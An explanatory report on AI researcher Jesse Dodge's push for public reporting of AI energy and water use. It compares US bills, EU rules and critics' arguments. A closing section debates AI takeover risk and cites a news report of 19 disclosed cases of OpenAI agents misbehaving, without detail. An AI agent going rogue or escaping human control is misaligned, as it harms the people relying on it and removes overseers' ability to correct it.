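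Calling this Jevons paradox requires evidence that lower costs caused the growth. People might have used chatbots more anyway because the answers got better, and the OLMo study does not separate the two causes. The cause hardly matters for disclosure, because showing whether total energy use is rising requires a figure for the total rather than one per prompt.

In 2024, Dodge doubted that the most capable systems would become a lot more efficient. If he meant the energy needed for an answer of a given quality, he was too pessimistic, since Google's 2025 figures and the Llama comparison both point to large savings. If he meant the energy used by whatever model is the most capable at the time, the evidence is thinner but supports him more. The Sustainable AI Group's 2026 estimates put the larger commercial models at nearly four times the energy use of the smaller ones. But those estimates compare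 models at one moment, and settling the question would take several years of figures for the leading companies' best models, which none of the sources here provides.

An energy total does not show sudden swings in power use. Morrison and colleagues warn that pauses to save progress can cause thousands of these swings in a single training run, and power grids have to absorb them. The programming library PyTorch now has a setting for this problem called PYTORCH_NO_POWERPLANT_BLOWUP.

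By 2025, Dodge and his co-authors wanted information that no researcher could supply alone: chip makers' manufacturing emissions, developers' failed runs, and the energy and water behind commercial services. They did not propose a specific law or penalty, and they said chip makers might release their figures "on a voluntary or compulsory basis". But they expected improvement to come only from voluntary efforts until reporting standards became widespread, and they did not think that was enough. "Policy action is needed", they wrote, to show the public the entire supply chain, from hardware manufacturing, data center construction and energy production to deployment and inference.

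## How do Dodge's demands compare with current law and with the objections?

The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for AI data centers to report their environmental effects, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Markey has introduced two versions of a bill to create a reporting system. The first, which Dodge discussed on Science Friday in February 2024, proposed voluntary reporting. The second, from June 2026, would make reporting mandatory, but for a narrower group of companies.

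### From a voluntary bill to a mandatory one

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (2024) would have let any organization that developed or operated an AI system voluntarily report its environmental impacts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, would have written the guidelines, which could have covered energy, water, pollution and electronic waste over the full lifecycle of models and hardware. Congress did not pass the bill, and AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

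Despite Dodge's meetings in Congress, neither sponsor's announcement lists him or Ai2 as a supporter. *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Investigate, Measure Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Senator Wyden's office, lists eight organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face, followed by "and more". The 2026 announcement from Senator Markey's office lists nine, none of them an AI company.

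The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* would require the operator of any AI data center above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. That is a high threshold. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), puts the average draw of a server with eight H100 chips at about 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 50 megawatts would run roughly 39,000 of those chips if no power went to cooling.

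Under the 2026 bill, the EPA would first seek corrective action from an operator that broke the rules. If the operator had filed nothing six months after the due date, the agency could fine it, based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay. The bill therefore counts as mandatory reporting, and it is more specific than anything Dodge proposed in his interviews. But the fine is optional, and the penalty clause mentions only missing reports, so an operator that filed a thin or inaccurate report on time would apparently face only a demand to fix it. The bill also gives the EPA a year to finish a study of AI's impacts but sets no deadline for writing the reporting rules.

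The EPA would post the reports online, leaving out trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, which are covered by the fourth exemption of the Freedom of Information Act. The city of The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use secret, so some operators would probably try to withhold even basic totals. Whether they succeeded would depend largely on how hard the EPA pushed back. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center* (2026) reported in September that an EPA plan could make it harder for the public to learn about proposed AI data centers and comment on them.

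The bill is still a proposal. It went to two House committees on June 8, and its six House sponsors are all Democrats (LegiScan, 2026). The Senate version went to the Environment and Public Works Committee a day later (U.S. Senate, 2026). On November 27, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) still described what the bill "would require", although the headline could suggest that the change has already happened. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

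### What operators would leave out

The table sets the 2026 bill against the figures that Dodge has asked for in interviews and in papers with co-authors.

| Item | Operators' annual reports | EPA study |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Local pollution and noise; no explicit rule that operators split energy or water by site | How the choice of location changes the impacts |
| Water | Use and intensity | Effects on water quality and ecosystems |
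| Development runs | Only as part of total electricity use | Impacts of designing and developing models |
| Hardware manufacturing | Electronic waste only | Mining, manufacturing and transport |
| Inference | Part of total electricity use, plus "carbon intensity per task" | Impacts of deploying and using models |

The bill does not require operators to calculate total emissions. The closest item is "carbon intensity per task", but the bill does not define a task or specify whether a company may count purchased clean power. The EPA could settle both points in its rules. If it also required separate figures for each site, outsiders could calculate location-based emissions from the site's electricity use and the local grid's emissions rate.

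The bigger loss comes from the choice of who reports. The 2024 bill covered developers that volunteered to report. The 2026 bill covers only operators, so a developer that rents its computing would report nothing. Suppose Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 7B in a 50-megawatt data center. At full load, such a site uses the run's 157 megawatt-hours in a little over three hours, and up to 438,000 megawatt-hours in a year. Nobody could identify the run in the annual total, let alone the development work before it. If a developer spread its work over several companies' sites, no single report would cover all of it.

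It still makes sense to start with operators because they have the electricity and water meters, which a customer renting a few hundred GPUs usually cannot see. Google and other companies that run their own data centers would also have to report as operators, although the bill does not explicitly require them to split the total by model or separate training from inference.

### What reaches the public in Europe

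The European Union has one set of rules for AI developers and another for data centers. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) analyzes both as they stood in October 2024. The European Commission was due to report on further data center measures by May 2025, so some details may have changed since.

Unlike the 2026 US bill, the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document the energy they used to develop them. Companies may estimate this figure from the computing resources they used. The Act does not cover water or the energy used for inference. It also exempts most open-source models, so a developer as open as Ai2 would probably not have to provide an energy figure. Any figures that companies supply go to the authorities, and confidentiality clauses keep them from the public.

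The data center rules apply to any site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, about a hundredth of the US bill's threshold. Operators report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy use to an EU database every year. Ebert and colleagues write that operators must also make information public themselves, but the Commission publishes its own indicators, such as PUE, only in aggregate. People living near a data center therefore can't look up its results in the Commission's figures.

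EU law requires more of the reporting Dodge wants than US law does, but neither gives the public a model's full footprint. The developer's report leaves out water, and the data center's report doesn't identify the model. Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act partly fixes this by requiring data center operators to tell each customer every year how much energy the customer's work used. Ebert and colleagues propose that developers disclose the typical energy use of an inference and that companies deploying the models disclose how many inferences they run. Multiplying the two would give the total energy used for inference, provided that "typical" meant the mean rather than the median, which Google used for its 2025 figure.

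### Should standards come first?

Castro (2024) argued for voluntary disclosure in *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, less than three weeks before Dodge's Science Friday interview. He proposed that NIST and the Department of Energy develop standard tests for training and inference, and that the White House then ask the leading developers to commit to publishing their energy use and emissions. He and Dodge wanted many of the same figures, and differed mainly over whether the law should require companies to publish them.

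Castro's best evidence is the poor record of past estimates. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that one automated search for a better translation model had emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide. People involved in the work later reported that the true figure was 88 times smaller. Measurement is still inconsistent; Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan found a 58-fold spread between footprint calculators.

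This is a strong argument for standards but a weak one for leaving disclosure voluntary. The 2019 researchers got the number wrong because they were outsiders, and people with inside knowledge corrected it. The tenfold gap between de Vries's estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query and Epoch AI's 0.3 has a similar cause. De Vries assumed 1,500 words per exchange and chips running at full power, while Epoch assumed about 400 words and chips at 70% of peak. OpenAI could settle both points from its own records.

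Standards can come before a mandate. Under the 2026 bill, NIST would convene a group of experts on measurement, and the EPA would consult them before setting its requirements. Companies have also had almost three years to disclose voluntarily since Castro wrote. Google's 2025 paper was a real contribution, but in September 2026 Heatmap News still found no company comparing its own models.

The practical version of Castro's worry is that some operators can't yet measure everything. In a 2023 industry survey that Ebert and colleagues cite, 66% of data centers could track power at least for each rack of servers, but only about a third could match power readings to individual servers. A law could require site totals fairly soon, but figures for each AI model would take longer at many sites.

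In April 2026, ITIF argued that total electricity use is not a problem in itself, and that NIST should develop standard measures of energy per unit of useful work, such as the number of tokens a model produces per joule. These would help buyers compare models and would show whether a rise in electricity use came from waste or from more output. They would not show how much a data center adds to demand on a local grid. ITIF is closer to Dodge on water, where it wants the EPA to set a standard accounting method so that operators' reports are consistent and comparable.

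### Would a green label be enough?

In *Reducing AI's Carbon Footprint*, a 2025 law journal article, Schaeffer argues that certification is better for now than "data sharing", by which he means forcing technology companies to share their training data with each other so that they need fewer data centers. This is not an objection to Dodge, because Schaeffer does not argue against publishing energy figures.

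Schaeffer's alternative is a "green" label for AI products, modeled on the organic label for food. Consumers could reward efficient companies without the government forcing anyone to take part. But a company with poor figures could choose not to apply. Schaeffer accepts that the label would need verification to prevent greenwashing, so someone would still have to measure energy use and check the results. The label would work better alongside mandatory reporting than in place of it.

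He also raises a legal obstacle, the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a rule of vast economic and political significance. He applies it to data sharing, but an agency that created an emissions mandate on its own might face the same challenge. Congress could largely avoid the problem by passing a law like the 2026 bill, which would give the EPA explicit authority.

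Schaeffer credits the Allen Institute with proposing labels for carbon-neutral "green" AI and non-carbon-neutral "red" AI. He seems to have garbled the 2019 *Green AI* paper, which applied those terms to research rather than products. He also cites the 626,000-pound estimate as the emissions from training a single AI tool, years after the correction. This is a reason to expect less from disclosure, since people may keep repeating a wrong figure after the right one is published.

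### Small per user, large in total

Masley's argument in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* would make reporting seem less urgent, though he doesn't oppose it. He objects to articles that compare a training run's emissions with those from one person's flights or car, and instead divides the emissions among the hundreds of millions of people who use the model. For GPT-4, he takes a high estimate of 15,000 tonnes and 100 to 200 million weekly users, which gives 75 to 150 grams per user, about as much as manufacturing a CD emits. For a current model, he uses 80,000 tonnes and ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, which gives 89 grams.

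Masley is right that training emissions are a poor reason for an individual to feel guilty about using a chatbot, but the emissions per user depend heavily on the number of users. He puts the training emissions of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 154,000 tonnes, or 171 grams per user if it had as many users as ChatGPT. If it had 50 million users, the figure would be about 3 kilograms each.

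Masley's inputs are also outside estimates. The two he cites for GPT-4's training differ almost threefold, and his range for a current model runs from 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes. He notes Epoch AI's estimate that developing a leading model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Ai2's figures for OLMo give a ratio of about 1.5 for emissions. If developers published their own ratios, Masley could make his case with much more confidence, or might have to revise it.

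Per-user figures also don't help anyone plan for total electricity demand, which the grid has to supply however small each user's share is. Masley concedes that training may grow to whole percentage points of US electricity use within a few years.

In June 2026, Maksimov cited this need to argue for mandatory federal reporting in *Information Is Power*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. During the 1973 oil embargo, the US government depended on voluntary data from energy companies and could not judge how bad the shortage was. Congress responded by creating the agencies that led to today's Energy Information Administration (EIA). Maksimov sees a similar gap now. In Virginia, 60 data centers switched to their own generators at once, and grid operators had to quickly cut power plant output to prevent wider outages. A 2024 study of thirteen major data center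 operators found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

The EIA is running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in three regions, and its head has said that a mandatory national survey will eventually follow. Maksimov wants Congress to write that into law and require separate figures for training and inference, which the 2026 bill would not explicitly do. But her proposal covers only electricity, and it would let the EIA anonymize and combine the data before release. Such data would suit grid planners, but not a farmer near The Dalles or a researcher choosing a cleaner data center.

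### Present harms and AI takeover

Dodge also argued that AI's environmental costs deserved attention ahead of more dramatic risks. When Flatow asked him on Science Friday whether he feared AI as much as some people do, he said no. He said that people from the effective altruism movement had warned congressional staff that AI might take over the world or gain access to nuclear weapons, and that many of the staff decided not to worry about it for now after they asked for evidence or an example and got none. Dodge called this "the right choice" and said that such problems "might exist someday", whereas job displacement and the environmental impact were real problems today.

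He applied this test unevenly. Minutes earlier, he had said chatbots were "not replacing people's jobs quite yet". The environmental harm was better documented, partly by his own measurements.

Many AI researchers disagree with him about takeover. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The case for acting early is that a takeover might be irreversible, so waiting for an example could mean acting too late. On this view, the evidence to look for is smaller failures of control. Congress can take those seriously without neglecting electricity and water, since different agencies can work on each.

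By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases make it harder to dismiss concerns about losing control of AI as lacking any evidence, but none was a takeover, and they are irrelevant to whether data centers should report their energy use.
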